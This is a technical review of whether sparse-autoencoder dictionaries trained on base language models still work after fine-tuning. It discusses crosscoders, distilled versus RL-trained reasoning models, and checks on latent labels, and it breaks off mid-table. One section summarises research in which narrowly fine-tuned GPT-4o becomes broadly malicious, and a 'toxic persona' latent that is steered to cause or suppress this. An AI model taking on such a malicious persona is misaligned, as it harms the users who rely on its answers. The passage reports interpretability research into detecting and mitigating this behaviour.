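Wang, Asilis and colleagues (2025), in *Resa*, trained a dictionary on one 1.5B reasoning model, froze the dictionary, and inserted it after layer 12 of a related one. They then trained small additions to the second model's weights to make its predictions with the dictionary match its predictions without it. Because this training adapts the second model to the dictionary, good performance afterwards doesn't show that the dictionary fitted at the start.

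### Which directions are new in a distilled model

Crosscoders offer a way to look for directions that a base dictionary would lack. A crosscoder has one set of latents for two models and gives each latent a separate decoder direction in each model. If $d_k^{\text{base}}$ and $d_k^{\text{tuned}}$ are the two directions for latent $k$, the normalised relative norm is

$$\mathrm{NRN}_k = \frac{\lVert d_k^{\text{tuned}} \rVert_1}{\lVert d_k^{\text{base}} \rVert_1 + \lVert d_k^{\text{tuned}} \rVert_1}$$

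A latent scores 0 if only the base model uses it, 0.5 if both models use it equally, and 1 if only the fine-tuned model uses it.

Baek and Tegmark (2025), in *Towards Understanding Distilled Reasoning Models*, trained crosscoders with 32,768 latents on Qwen models and their R1 distillations at 1.5B, 7B and 14B parameters. They used activations from the residual stream halfway through each model, on 200 million tokens of reasoning traces and 200 million of general text. Each latent was scored by how specific it was to one model or the other. Most scores were close to 0.5, and the number of latents fell off roughly exponentially towards both ends of the scale. Some of the latents most specific to the distilled models responded to checking a calculation, and others to noticing a possible mistake, often at the word "wait".

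To test whether such latents matter, Baek and Tegmark looked at words that mark a step in reasoning, such as "Wait", "Therefore" and "Alternatively". They zeroed latents that were often active at those words and scored above 0.5. The distilled model's score for the target word dropped significantly, while the base model's barely changed. The selection explains part of this difference, because a latent scoring above 0.5 has a longer direction in the distilled model, so zeroing it removes more from that model. Steering the base model with its own related latents also did not make it correct itself more. That supports their view that the base model had a latent for the word "wait" but not for self-correction.

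Their 14B crosscoder had a higher average score than the smaller ones, which they read as a sign that larger distilled models may have more directions of their own. But the 1.5B and 7B distillations come from Qwen2.5-Math, which had already been trained heavily on mathematics, while the 14B one comes from the general Qwen2.5, so distillation may have had more to add to the 14B model.

Baek and Tegmark had no model trained by reinforcement learning to compare with. Shi, Han and colleagues (2026) made that comparison in *Why Does Reinforcement Learning Generalize?* They trained Qwen3-4B-Base and Qwen2.5-7B in two ways on the same dataset, once by supervised fine-tuning on a teacher's reasoning and once by reinforcement learning. Both methods left most latents shared with the base model. But supervised fine-tuning produced a substantial number of latents scoring above 0.8, some close to 1, and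 a noticeable number close to 0, while reinforcement learning produced few at either end. A crosscoder trained on a base model and both of its fine-tuned versions at once showed the same contrast, as did a repeat of the experiment on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct.

The difference between the two comparisons is more informative than the number of model-specific latents in either, because a crosscoder can misclassify a shared feature as specific to one model. Both comparisons used the same method, so an artefact could explain the difference only if it affected one kind of training much more than the other.

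*Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Robustness in Finetuned Reasoning Models* uses a crosscoder analysis and finds, by contrast, that supervised fine-tuning on reasoning text repurposes features the base model already has, and suppresses some that only the base model uses, rather than creating new ones. Both papers find suppression, so a dictionary trained on a distilled model may lack some directions needed when it is transferred back to the base model. They disagree on whether the fine-tuned model has new directions that a base dictionary would miss.

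### Rebuilding a reasoning model from its base

Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2026) took a different approach in *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When*. For nine pairs of models, they tested in four steps how much of the reasoning model's ability the base model can reproduce with a little help.

1. They averaged the reasoning model's activations over each sentence of its reasoning and trained a tiny TopK dictionary on the averages. The ones they selected had 5 to 15 latents, each standing for a category of reasoning step.
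2. They ran the base model over the reasoning model's text and found the positions where the two predicted different next tokens.
3. For each category, they trained a vector that makes the base model more likely to predict the reasoning model's token when added to the base model's activations. They added it about 37% of the way through the network, with a small network setting its strength.
4. They let the base model write solutions. Wherever the two models disagreed on the next token, the tiny dictionary picked a category from the reasoning model's activation, and they added that category's vector to the base model.

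The result is a hybrid in which the base model writes the text and the reasoning model decides when to apply each kind of step. Its score is the share of the accuracy gap it closes:

$$\text{gap recovered} = \frac{\text{hybrid} - \text{base}}{\text{reasoning} - \text{base}}$$

Across three sets of mathematics problems, the hybrids recovered an average of about 76% of the gap for four models trained only by reinforcement learning. The stated average for distilled models is 11%, but this matches the published results only if QwQ-32B is included, which had supervised fine-tuning followed by reinforcement learning. The four distilled pairs alone average about 8.5%.

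The most useful comparison is between three reasoning models that all started from Qwen2.5-32B. These are their results on the MATH500 problems:

| Reasoning model | Training | Base accuracy | Hybrid accuracy | Reasoning model's accuracy | Gap recovered | Tokens steered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open-Reasoner-Zero-32B | Reinforcement learning | 61.1% | 81.8% | 95.8% | 59.8% | 12.2% |
| R1-Distill-32B | Distillation | 61.0% | 66.4% | 97.5% | 14.8% | 23.4% |
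| QwQ-32B | Both | 60.9% | 66.3% | 98.3% | 14.3% | 22.7% |

The gaps are almost equally wide, so dividing by a small number doesn't explain the difference in recovery. The hybrid for the distilled model also did worse despite steering nearly twice as many tokens.

Venhoff and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning mainly teaches a model when to use mechanisms it already has, while distillation also changes the mechanisms. Their controls support the claim about reinforcement learning. In the 1.5B and 32B reinforcement learning pairs, replacing the trained vectors with random ones of the same length pushed recovery below zero, and choosing categories at random cut it from about 77% to 20–28%. The claim about distillation rests on a failure to recover more of the gap in distilled models, which is harder to interpret. As they acknowledge, better ways of finding the vectors might recover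 more of it.

Distilled models also show evidence of reusing directions from their base models. Venhoff and colleagues cite Ward and others (2025), who found directions in base models that steer reasoning. In the best-known case, a direction taken from the base model makes the distilled model backtrack, which means it abandons a line of working and tries again. A base dictionary that contained this direction could reconstruct it in both models, although the distilled model uses it in a new way.

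In *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?*, Du, Tang and colleagues (2026) trained one TopK dictionary on pooled activations from Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct and its checkpoints during reinforcement learning on mathematics, then compared the latents' average strengths over 13 checkpoints. Most of the change was in about ten latents, and the largest change in any latent rose from 0.013 at layer 6 to 0.060 at layer 27, near the output. This isn't a test of transfer, because the dictionary was trained on activations from every version of the model.

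The latents that grew stronger mostly corresponded to the layout of a solution, such as arithmetic operators, formula delimiters and breaks between steps. Adding their directions to the original model raised strict accuracy, which requires the right answer in the right format, from 5.0% to 19.2%, compared with 17.5% after reinforcement learning. Accuracy that ignored the format changed much less, but longer training raised it from 30.0% to 40.8%. Longer training therefore improved the reasoning itself, so the formatting result may describe only the early part of a long run. The dictionary was trained on activations at the last token of the prompt, before any reasoning had begun, so it may miss directions that appear later.

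### A sparse account of what distillation changes

A distilled model can differ from its base in ways that are easy to describe and still hard for a base dictionary to reconstruct. Hu, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *Transcoder Adapters for Reasoning-Model Diffing*, studied Qwen2.5-Math-7B and its R1 distillation by modelling the change in each layer's feed-forward part, or MLP. They kept the base model's MLP and trained a sparse network $T$ beside it, so that

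$$\mathrm{MLP}_{\text{base}}(x) + T(x) \approx \mathrm{MLP}_{\text{distilled}}(x)$$

Each of the 28 layers has such an adapter, with 8,192 latents. The rest of the network, including attention, comes from the distilled model. Hu and colleagues trained adapters with an average of 0.1 to 10 active latents per layer, whereas a sparse network typically needs 20 to 200 to reconstruct everything at a layer.

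The base model's most likely next token differed from the distilled model's on 39.2% of tokens. Combining the distilled model's attention with the base model's MLPs lowered this to 28.5%. Adding the sparsest adapter to that combination cut it to 13.6%, with about three active latents per token across the whole network. The densest adapter reached 9.2%, close to the 8.5% from retraining the MLPs in full. On reasoning benchmarks, the adapters typically recovered 50–90% of the accuracy that distillation had added.

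This is encouraging for transfer because a small number of additions accounts for much of what distillation changed in the MLPs. But each addition could lie along a direction the base dictionary already has, or along a new one. Hu and colleagues similarly point out that the text that activates an adapter latent shows where new computation happens, but not whether the representation is new. A tester could check this directly by measuring how well a few latents from a base dictionary can rebuild each of the adapter's decoder directions.

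A language model classified 7,000 of the adapter latents using examples of text that activates them. About 48% seemed to represent ordinary language, 37% concerned technical subjects such as mathematics and code, and only 8.6% were specific to reasoning. If the classification is roughly right, most of what a base dictionary might miss in this model is unrelated to backtracking or self-correction, so a test limited to words such as "wait" would leave out most of the change.

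### The effect of reading reasoning text

Reasoning traces differ from web pages in style and length, and either difference can spoil a dictionary's reconstructions even if fine-tuning has no effect. In *I Have Covered All the Bases Here*, Galichin, Dontsov and colleagues (2026) tried to separate the effect of the text from that of the model. They trained a dictionary with 65,536 latents at layer 19 of R1's Llama 8B distillation, on equal amounts of chat data and reasoning traces. They then selected 200 latents using a score based on words typical of reasoning, and verified by hand that 46 of them represented uncertainty, exploration or reflection.

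They next trained a dictionary on the base model, Llama 3.1 8B, using general text, then trained it further in stages. At each stage they counted how many of the reasoning latents had a close match, defined as a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 between directions.

| Dictionary after further training on | 46 verified latents present | All 200 latents present |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (base model, general text) | 0% | 6% |
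| Reasoning model, general text | 0% | 9% |
| Base model, reasoning text | 4% | 17% |
| Base model with reasoning text, then reasoning model with reasoning text | 60% | 78% |
| Reasoning model with general text, then reasoning model with reasoning text | 51% | 73% |

Galichin, Dontsov and colleagues infer that these features arise only from reasoning training, and that neither the new text nor the new model alone is enough to reveal them. In the second row, the dictionary didn't learn these directions from general text even in the reasoning model, so a transfer test on web pages could give a good score without covering them.

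The third row is weaker evidence that the base model lacks the directions. A dictionary keeps only directions that help it reconstruct its training activations, and the base model may have some of these features but use them too rarely or weakly. The last two dictionaries also had two rounds of further training, while the intermediate ones had only one. A second round on the base model with reasoning text would be a fairer control. Galichin, Dontsov and colleagues also note that the threshold could miss a direction that had only rotated. Still, the jump from 4% to 60% is large, and it fits the crosscoder results on distilled models.

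The verified latents may not represent reasoning itself. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?* (2026) uses a simplified mathematical model to argue that sparsity favours simple cues that accompany reasoning over the reasoning itself, which may be spread across many dimensions. If so, a dictionary could have a strong latent for the word "wait" and none for the reconsideration that follows it. The Llama study started from such words when choosing latents, so it may have selected latents for these cues, although amplifying several of the chosen latents did lengthen the model's reasoning.

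The answers that Hu and colleagues studied range from about 4,000 tokens on MATH500 to about 13,000 on AIME25, a set of harder competition problems. The Llama Scope dictionaries were trained on sequences of 1,024 tokens, so most of such an answer lies beyond their training length. Even on the base model, their error was higher near the end of long documents. The dictionary for the distilled Llama model was also trained on 1,024-token sequences, so training on reasoning text doesn't by itself solve the problem.

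Goodfire observed that the latents active in R1 shift strongly between the prompt, the reasoning and the final response. R1 also has unusually strong activations near the end of its stock opening, "Okay, so the user has asked a question about…", while other models usually have them at the start of a response. A tester who filters out only the first few positions could leave these outliers in and mistake the dictionary's errors on them for a failure on reasoning.

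### Predictions for transfer

If reinforcement learning mostly changes when a model uses its existing mechanisms, a base dictionary should reconstruct the trained model's activations nearly as well as the base model's on the same text. Its latents would be active at different times, but their directions would still fit. The small change in the top-ranked latents in *SAEPO* is consistent with this. The 40–55% rise in reconstruction error on mathematics is less consistent, since a change in timing alone shouldn't raise the error that much. Small shifts in many directions could explain the rise, or combinations of latents that rarely occurred together during the dictionary's training.

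If distillation adds mechanisms, a base dictionary should leave more of the distilled model's activations unexplained, and training the dictionary on more reasoning text from the base model should not close the gap. But the 76% and 11% recovery figures don't strictly imply this. Venhoff and colleagues use "mechanism" to mean an operation, such as checking a result. A model can learn a new operation by connecting old directions in a new way, and a base dictionary would then transfer well despite the low recovery. A base dictionary could also transfer poorly despite high recovery, because the vectors that worked for reinforcement learning came from optimisation and don't have to match any of the dictionary's latents.

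The indirect evidence also conflicts on how model size affects transfer. In the hybrid experiments, the 1.5B and 8B distilled pairs recovered essentially nothing, while the 14B and 32B pairs recovered about 15–20%. Venhoff and colleagues suggest that larger base models already have more of what distillation teaches, which implies that transfer should improve with size. Baek and Tegmark's crosscoder results suggest the opposite. Testing base dictionaries on distillations of several sizes would help settle this, preferably using base models with similar amounts of mathematical training.

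### Separating three causes of failure

A dictionary trained on the base model with web text may do badly on a reasoning model's traces for several reasons. The traces may be longer than the web text or of a different kind, the reasoning model may have new directions, or it may use old directions at new moments. Two further measurements can distinguish these causes. The first applies the same dictionary to the base model while it reads the traces. The second trains another dictionary on the base model, partly with full-length traces, and transfers it to the reasoning model.

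| Cause | Web-text dictionary, base model reading traces | Trace-trained base dictionary, moved to the reasoning model |
|---|---|---|
| Longer or different text | Error is already high | Error stays low |
| New directions | Error is low | Error rises and is concentrated in a few directions |
| Old directions at new moments | Error is low | Error stays fairly low, but latents are active at different rates |

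The base and fine-tuned models should process identical traces, as in *SAEPO*. Plotting the error against position in the trace then separates the effects of length and style, because errors due to length grow through the trace, while unfamiliar notation or vocabulary should cause errors wherever it appears.

New directions may barely change the average FVU. If they are active on 5% of tokens and carry a fifth of the variance there, they raise it by only about one percentage point. The tester should therefore also measure FVU separately on the tokens where the two models' predictions differ, since new directions are more likely to matter there. A principal component analysis of the reconstruction errors can show whether they are concentrated in a few directions. A dictionary trained on the target model is still needed as the reference.

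Using existing directions at different tokens is the least likely of the three changes to ruin a reconstruction, because the dictionary already contains those directions. It can still cause some error. If the reasoning model combines more features at one token than the base model did, a TopK dictionary may not be able to activate enough latents, so the tester should repeat the measurement with a larger K. With a ReLU or JumpReLU dictionary, the same change may raise L0. If the reconstruction stays good and only the latents' activation rates change, the dictionary has transferred by the FVU measure, but labels based on the base model's text may no longer describe what its latents do.

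The tester should run all of these tests on a distilled model and a reinforcement learning model with the same base. The three descendants of Qwen2.5-32B meet that condition, but the smaller pairs that Shi and colleagues trained on identical data take less compute and are better controlled. If reinforcement learning changes timing, the trace-trained base dictionary should nearly match the target-trained one on the reinforcement learning model. If distillation adds new directions, the base dictionary should fall clearly short on the distilled model. A similar gap on both models would be evidence against using the hybrid results as a guide to transfer.

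## Checking that each latent still means the same thing

A person or a language model usually labels a latent with a short phrase, such as "legal text", after reading the passages that activated it most in the base model. After fine-tuning, the dictionary still converts a given activation vector into the same latents, but the model may produce that vector on different text, or its later layers may use it differently. Either change can make the label wrong without affecting the reconstruction scores.

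### How a label can fail while reconstruction holds

Suppose two latents, labeled "French" and "legal text", have perpendicular unit directions $d_1$ and $d_2$. In the base model, French text adds $d_1$ to the activation. After fine-tuning, it adds $(d_1 + d_2)/\sqrt{2}$ instead. The dictionary can reconstruct this perfectly by activating both latents at 0.71, but now the "legal text" latent is active on French recipes. Of the usual metrics, only L0 changes, rising slightly, and in a TopK dictionary L0 is fixed, so none of them change.

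Gupte, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Representational Change Under Self-Consuming Training*, give a general version of this argument for a linear autoencoder. If a rotation $Q$ turns the decoder $W$ into $WQ$, the reconstruction stays the same, because

$$WQQ^\top W^\top = WW^\top$$

but the latents change from $z$ to $Q^\top z$. A classifier that uses all the latents can do as well as before, while a concept that one latent used to represent may now be spread over many. Sparsity discourages this in a real dictionary, so the argument only shows that it is possible.

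One experiment trained Pythia-160M for five rounds on text it had generated, and a second copy on real text for comparison. Training the original dictionary further on each copy removed most of the difference in explained variance. But classifiers limited to the best one, two or five latents still did worse on the self-trained copy, while classifiers with access to every latent did about equally well on both. The information was still present but less concentrated in single latents.

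Gemma 2 2B showed no consistent loss of this kind after the same adjustment. The treatment was also harsher than most fine-tuning, since it left Pythia's perplexity at 2.13 times that of the comparison copy. It is still unknown how often ordinary chat training causes this kind of loss.

Even on the original model, low reconstruction error doesn't determine a unique set of latents. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (2026) finds that latents that depend on the random training seed can still be useful for reconstruction.

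### Checks for a single latent

The easiest check is to run both models on the same text, record the latent's strength at every token and correlate the two series. A correlation near 1 means that the latent is active in the same places and varies in the same way. The correlation would still be 1 if the latent became twice as strong everywhere, but the ratio of the average strengths would show that change.

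A second check compares how the latent directly affects the output in the two models. Each model's unembedding matrix $W_U$ turns the final activation into a score for every token in the vocabulary, so multiplying the latent's decoder direction by $W_U$ gives a score for how strongly the latent directly promotes each token. A tester can correlate these scores between the two models.

Neither number replaces reading the passages on which the latent is most active. The tester should collect these by running the fine-tuned model on the kind of text it is meant for, and describe them before looking at the old label. A language model can do this for thousands of latents. *SAEBench* includes a detection score, which measures how accurately an evaluator model predicts whether a latent is active somewhere in a passage. Giving the evaluator the old label and passages from the fine-tuned model would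 show whether the label has become less accurate.

However, *Active Budget Can Kill Sensitivity* (2026) points out that a latent may look coherent on its top examples but fail to activate on rewordings of the same content. Testing rewordings on both models separates latents that already failed in the base model from those that fine-tuning disturbed.

The last check is intervention. The tester either adds a multiple of the latent's decoder direction to the activations, which is called steering, or removes the direction, and then sees whether the output changes as expected from the label. This shows how later layers use the direction, but not when the model produces it on its own, so a label needs support from both the top examples and the intervention.

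### Latents that transfer when the dictionary fails

Kutsyk and colleagues ran both correlation checks on their Python and mathematics models. They sampled 1,000 latents per pair, leaving out any that were active on more than 1 in 10 tokens or fewer than 1 in 100,000. They also compared how often each latent was active before and after fine-tuning.

| Pair | Mean activation similarity | Mean logit similarity | Correlation of log activation rates |
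|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma v1 2B base and Python model | 0.39 | 0.952 | 0.47 |
| Mistral-7B base and MetaMath | 0.958 | 0.9996 | 0.94 |

On the Mistral pair, where reconstruction worsened modestly, most latents had an activation similarity above 0.9, so they were largely unchanged. More surprisingly, the base Gemma dictionary's explained variance on the Python model was −1,027%, but about 10% of the sampled latents still had an activation similarity above 0.8. A reconstruction is a sum of the latents' contributions, so a minority of badly wrong latents can ruin it while others still activate on the same text as before.

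Kutsyk and colleagues caution that the 10% could be noise, and their design doesn't rule that out. In a sample of 256,000 tokens, the rarest latents in their range are active on only two or three tokens, too few for a reliable correlation. The team also removed outlier tokens only when calculating loss and explained variance, so the first token of each passage presumably stayed in this comparison. The two models' activations were almost identical on first tokens, so any latent active mainly on those would appear to have transferred. Dropping first tokens and requiring, say, at least 50 active tokens per latent would make the test fairer. Nobody on the project reread the surviving latents' examples, so their labels remain unconfirmed.

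The logit similarity of 0.952 on Gemma is weak evidence that the latents kept their meaning, as Kutsyk and colleagues realised after publishing. The same dictionary supplies the decoder direction $d_i$ in both models, so the check compares $W_U d_i$ with $W_U' d_i$. A high score shows that fine-tuning barely changed the unembedding matrix. The check doesn't test whether the fine-tuned model still represents the feature along $d_i$, and it skips every layer between the dictionary and the output. The comparison is more useful when the two models have separate dictionaries. For a transferred dictionary, steering both models is a better test of the latent's effect.

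### The explained ratio and the intersection ratio

Galichin and colleagues propose that base dictionaries work on chat models because of feature drift, meaning that fine-tuning changes when existing features are active but does not create new ones. To test this, they ran 10 million tokens of web text through the base and chat versions of their six models and kept only the tokens on which the base and chat activations had a cosine similarity below 0.9. The median share of tokens kept across the models was 13.0% at the early layers, 17.1% at the middle layers and 12.7% at the late layers.

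Let $x$ be the base model's activation on such a token, $x'$ the chat model's, and $\hat{x}'$ the base dictionary's reconstruction of $x'$. The explained ratio is

$$\mathrm{ER} = \frac{\mathrm{MSE}(x', \hat{x}')}{\mathrm{MSE}(x', x)}$$

If $A$ and $A'$ are the sets of latents active on $x$ and $x'$, the intersection ratio is

$$\mathrm{IR} = \frac{|A \cap A'|}{|A \cup A'|}$$

The explained ratio ranged from 0.3 to 0.7 across models and layers, and the intersection ratio ranged from 0.1 to 0.5. Galichin and colleagues take the explained ratios to mean that the dictionary captures patterns specific to the chat model, and the intersection ratios to mean that it does so with different latents. They conclude that the two results together confirm drift.

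The explained ratio is a weak test because the filter almost guarantees a value below 1. When two activations have a cosine of at most 0.9, no rescaling of one brings it close to the other:

$$\lVert x' - x \rVert_2^2 \;\ge\; (1 - 0.9^2)\,\lVert x' \rVert_2^2 = 0.19\,\lVert x' \rVert_2^2$$

So the ratio falls below 1 whenever the dictionary's squared error is less than 19% of the chat activation's squared length, and most working dictionaries probably meet that standard. The comparison also favors the dictionary, which receives $x'$ and only has to copy it, while the other estimate, $x$, comes from a different model.

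A dictionary could miss an entirely new direction and still score well. For example, if two activations have equal length and a cosine of 0.85, the squared distance between them is 30% of their squared length. If the chat model has added a direction that accounts for 10% of the squared length, the dictionary misses all of it, and the dictionary's ordinary error is another 5%, then the explained ratio is 0.15/0.30 = 0.5, in the middle of the published range.

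Without the filter, the same kind of dictionary could fail, because the ratio depends heavily on how far apart the selected activations are. At a cosine of 0.97, the squared distance between activations of equal length is only 6% of their squared length, so a dictionary with a 10% error would have a ratio of about 1.7. The ratio also depends on the relative scale of the two models' activations. Galichin and colleagues say they divided each model's activations by their mean squared length, which wouldn't put the two models on the same scale unless they meant its square root. Any remaining difference in scale would tend to increase the denominator, which lowers the ratio and makes the dictionary look better.

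A more direct test asks how much of the change itself the dictionary captures:

$$\frac{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert (x' - x) - (\hat{x}' - \hat{x}) \rVert_2^2}{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert x' - x \rVert_2^2}$$

A value near 0 means the latents account for how fine-tuning changed these activations. Errors the dictionary makes identically on both models cancel out, while a new direction the dictionary can't represent stays in the numerator.

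The intersection ratio is easier to interpret as a count. These dictionaries activate 100 latents per token, so if $s$ of them are active in both models, the ratio is $s/(200 - s)$. A ratio of 0.5 means that the models share about 67 latents, and a ratio of 0.1 means that they share about 18. Sharing only 18 is a large turnover, but the filter selected tokens whose activations had changed most, so some turnover was inevitable.

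Galichin and colleagues acknowledge that a low ratio could also come from poor reconstruction. They rule this out because transfer had worsened reconstruction by only 7–9% in their earlier tests. But those figures are averages over all tokens of chat text, and this analysis uses a small, unusual share of web text. If a model change raised average error by 2–3 percentage points and all of that increase fell on 15% of tokens, the error on those tokens would be 13–20 points higher. Reporting FVU for the filtered tokens alone would settle this.

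The ratio also lacks a baseline for latents that switch on and off near the TopK cut-off. *Active Budget Can Kill Sensitivity* explains that a latent drops out when others overtake it, even if the model's evidence for its feature hasn't changed. *Sparse Autoencoder Attribution Graphs Are Decided at the Margin* (2026) shows that many latents sit close to the cut-off. Across five pairs of public TopK dictionaries, zeroing a single latent at one layer changed which latents were active at a later layer in 74–89% of cases. A latent that crosses the cut-off jumps from zero to roughly the cut-off value, so a tiny shift in the activation produces a visible change in the list of active latents. In the paper's ReLU pair, at least one latent crossed zero in 69% of cases, but such latents accounted for only 5% of the total change.

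The prompt can also change which latents are active. *Representation Redistribution in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) uses the same overlap measure with a frozen dictionary and finds that changing the context or the wrapping around a prompt affects the active latents more than small local edits do.

Flicker alone probably can't explain an intersection ratio of 0.1, since that requires more than 80 of 100 latents to change, but it could account for part of a ratio of 0.5. A tester could measure the baseline by adding random vectors to the base model's activations, each as long as the change that fine-tuning made, and computing the ratio again. Weighting the overlap by strength would also help, because latents near the cut-off would then count for less:

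$$\frac{\sum_i \min(f_i(x), f_i(x'))}{\sum_i \max(f_i(x), f_i(x'))}$$

### Latents for refusal

Galichin and colleagues also tested how well latents from the base dictionary could rebuild the refusal direction, which largely controls whether Gemma 2 2B refuses harmful requests. A direction built from the 64 latents that responded most to harmful requests in the chat model had a cosine similarity of 0.51 with the refusal direction. A direction built from the 64 that responded most in the base model had a similarity of 0.34, and the two sets shared only five latents. In interventions on the chat model, the first direction had a strong effect on refusal and the second had much less.

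This is better evidence for drift than the two ratios because it connects particular latents of a base dictionary to something the chat model does. But a cosine of 0.51 accounts for only 26% of the direction's squared length ($0.51^2$). The rest could lie in other latents or outside the dictionary.

*Understanding Refusal in Language Models with Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) gives some idea of the split because it used a whole dictionary instead of only 64 latents. In its tests on Gemma, the base dictionary reconstructed the refusal direction with a cosine of 0.86, and dictionaries trained further on chat logs reached 0.98. By the same calculation, the base dictionary missed about 26% of the direction's squared length and the further-trained ones about 4%. The two studies used different dictionaries, so these figures show only roughly what Galichin and colleagues' full dictionary would have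 captured.

The overlap of five latents is far above chance, since two random sets of 64 from a dictionary of 65,536 would share only 0.06 on average. However, the chat model received each request in its chat template, while the base model received it as plain text followed by a line break. Some latents may therefore appear in only one set because of the template rather than fine-tuning. Running both models on both formats would separate the effects of format and fine-tuning.

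Even a perfect reconstruction wouldn't show that the latents' labels still apply. If a latent that represented, say, crime reporting in the base model now also helps to trigger refusals, its old label no longer fully describes what it does, even though its direction has transferred. Galichin and colleagues don't report what their 64 latents represented before chat training, so it's unclear how much the meanings changed.

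### Persona latents in GPT-4o

OpenAI's *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* combines more of the checks. It studies how a model fine-tuned to give bad advice on one narrow subject, such as car maintenance, starts giving malicious answers on unrelated subjects. The researchers looked for the latents involved in their GPT-4o base dictionary. In *Debugging misaligned completions with sparse-autoencoder latent attribution*, Dupre la Tour and Mossing (2025) describe the approach as first selecting the latents that differ most between the models and then testing them.

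For the first step, the OpenAI team ran GPT-4o and its fine-tuned versions on 44 prompts that tend to bring out the behaviour. They ranked all 2.1 million latents by how much their average strength had risen and kept the top 1,000. They then steered GPT-4o with each candidate, limiting the steering strength so that no more than 10% of the answers became incoherent. Ten latents stood out because adding their directions made the original GPT-4o misaligned and subtracting them made the misaligned versions behave better.

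The most influential latent became known as the "toxic persona" latent. Its top examples in web text were mostly quotations from morally questionable characters, and its top examples in chat logs included attempts to make a chatbot play a character without rules. One description fits both sets of examples despite the very different texts, and steering results in models from before and after fine-tuning are consistent with it. No label in a published case of transfer has received much more support than this.

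The increase in the latent's activation separated all the misaligned models in the main experiments from the aligned ones. The latent was hardly active in models fine-tuned on human-written answers, though some of these models also gave misaligned replies, but were often incoherent. In models trained on mixtures of good and bad data, its activation rose substantially with as little as 5% bad data, a level at which tests did not yet show misaligned behaviour.

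Ranking latents by their increase misses those that fine-tuning weakens, which could also matter. A follow-up, OpenAI's *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment*, reports that latents for a helpful assistant counteract this misalignment.

The conditions were also favourable. As *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* acknowledges, the fine-tuning was brief, the behaviour was already known and easy to measure, and the researchers expected the representations to stay similar. Longer training might require a crosscoder or another tool. The ten latents were also chosen by a search for latents that still worked. The study is strong evidence that some latents keep their meaning through fine-tuning, but it doesn't measure what share of the 2.1 million do.

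### Does every change in the latents come from the model?

*A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning* treats any change in a frozen dictionary's latents as a real shift in the representations of Gemma 3 1B. Three of its four fine-tuning tasks had 2,000 training examples, and the fourth, calling software tools, had only 50. These are the final cosine similarities between the original and fine-tuned models, using a dictionary with 262,144 latents:

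| Task | Activations, layer 7 | Activations, layer 22 | Latents, layer 7 | Latents, layer 22 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logical inference | 0.996 | 0.960 | 0.874 | 0.557 |
| School mathematics | 0.996 | 0.968 | 0.894 | 0.708 |
| Refusing harmful requests | 0.998 | 0.980 | 0.898 | 0.707 |
| Tool calling | 0.999 | 0.976 | 0.949 | 0.873 |

The paper's inference is true in a narrow sense. A frozen encoder is a fixed function, so its latents can change on the same text only if the model's activations do. But the size of that change doesn't necessarily measure how much the model's features have changed.

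The encoder can magnify a small shift. These are JumpReLU dictionaries, so a latent that crosses its threshold jumps from zero to at least the threshold value. If a token has 100 equally strong latents and 44 of them are replaced by others just as strong, the cosine similarity falls to 0.56, even if all 44 were close to their thresholds. Some of the change may also come from a poor fit, since the paper reports no reconstruction scores that could rule this out. It also doesn't compare the change with the effect of random shifts of the same size.

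The latents may carry more than amplified noise. At layer 22, the tool-calling model's activations changed slightly more than those of the model trained to refuse (similarity of 0.976 against 0.980), but its latents changed much less (0.873 against 0.707). If the change in latents depended only on the size of the activation shift, the tool-calling model's latents should have changed more too. This is weak evidence, because the paper measured each model on text from its own task, and the tool-calling test had just 13 examples.

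To identify which latents changed, the study finds the main directions in which fine-tuning moved the activations, pushes the original activations along each one, and records the latents that switch on or off. It concludes that safety training is unusual in affecting mostly the early layers, because 30 latents switched at layer 7 and only 10 at layer 22. But the method lists the top ten latents for each direction it flags as unusual, so these totals only show that it flagged three directions at layer 7 and one at layer 22. The similarities in the table suggest the opposite, since safety training changed the latents far more at layer 22 than at layer 7, and at layer 7 it changed them slightly less than the other two tasks with 2,000 examples did.

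The paper also relies directly on the labels to infer that fine-tuning disturbs code features even when the task has nothing to do with code. A language model sorted the switched latents into categories using their existing Neuronpedia descriptions, and "code" was the largest category at layer 22 for both mathematics (five of 20 latents) and logical inference (four of 10). These counts are small, and they mean little without the share of code-related labels in the whole dictionary.

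Relying on labels is also a problem because they usually describe a latent's strongest activations, while a latent that a small push can switch on or off is close to its threshold. Kutsyk and colleagues note that latents are often hard to interpret when they activate this weakly. Before concluding that a code feature has changed, a tester should read the tokens on which the latent switched on or off, and check whether "code" described its weak activations even in the original model.

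## Reusing, adjusting or retraining the dictionary

If a transferred dictionary doesn't work well enough, researchers can keep using it as it is, train it a little longer on the fine-tuned model, or train a new one from random weights. The first option requires no training text, the second a few million tokens, and the third hundreds of millions or billions. For either kind of training, the choice of text can matter more than the choice of model.

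### When the old dictionary is good enough

Many uses don't need an accurate reconstruction. To change the strength of latent $i$ from $f_i(x)$ to $f_i'$, a researcher can leave the model's own activation in place and add only the difference:

$$x \;\mapsto\; x + (f_i' - f_i(x))\,d_i$$

where $d_i$ is the latent's decoder direction. Whatever the dictionary fails to reconstruct stays in the activation, so a high FVU does no direct damage. Tracking one latent over a conversation needs only the encoder. For both purposes the checks on individual latents matter more than the reconstruction scores, and further training could even do harm by moving a direction that already works.

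Reuse is a poor choice for finding out what fine-tuning added, because a dictionary cannot reveal a direction it lacks.

### Training the old dictionary a little longer

The researchers who tested Mistral-7B and Qwen1.5 in 2024 also continued training their base Mistral dictionary on activations from the chat model. They used 5 million tokens, 0.6% of the 800 million they had used to train the chat dictionary from scratch. The learning rate was the same as in the original training, but it rose over the first 5% of the run and fell to zero over the last 20%. They kept the same L1 coefficient and applied it in full from the start.

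They also cut the batch size from 4,096 activations to 256. The short run therefore still made about 19,500 updates to the weights, a tenth of the roughly 195,000 in the original training. For Qwen, they used only 2.5 million activations. These are the results on the Pile, with outliers included:

| Chat model | Dictionary | L0 | Explained variance | Mean squared error | Loss with splice | Added loss |
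|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | Chat, from scratch | 101 | 69.4% | 1,054 | 1.78 | 0.08 |
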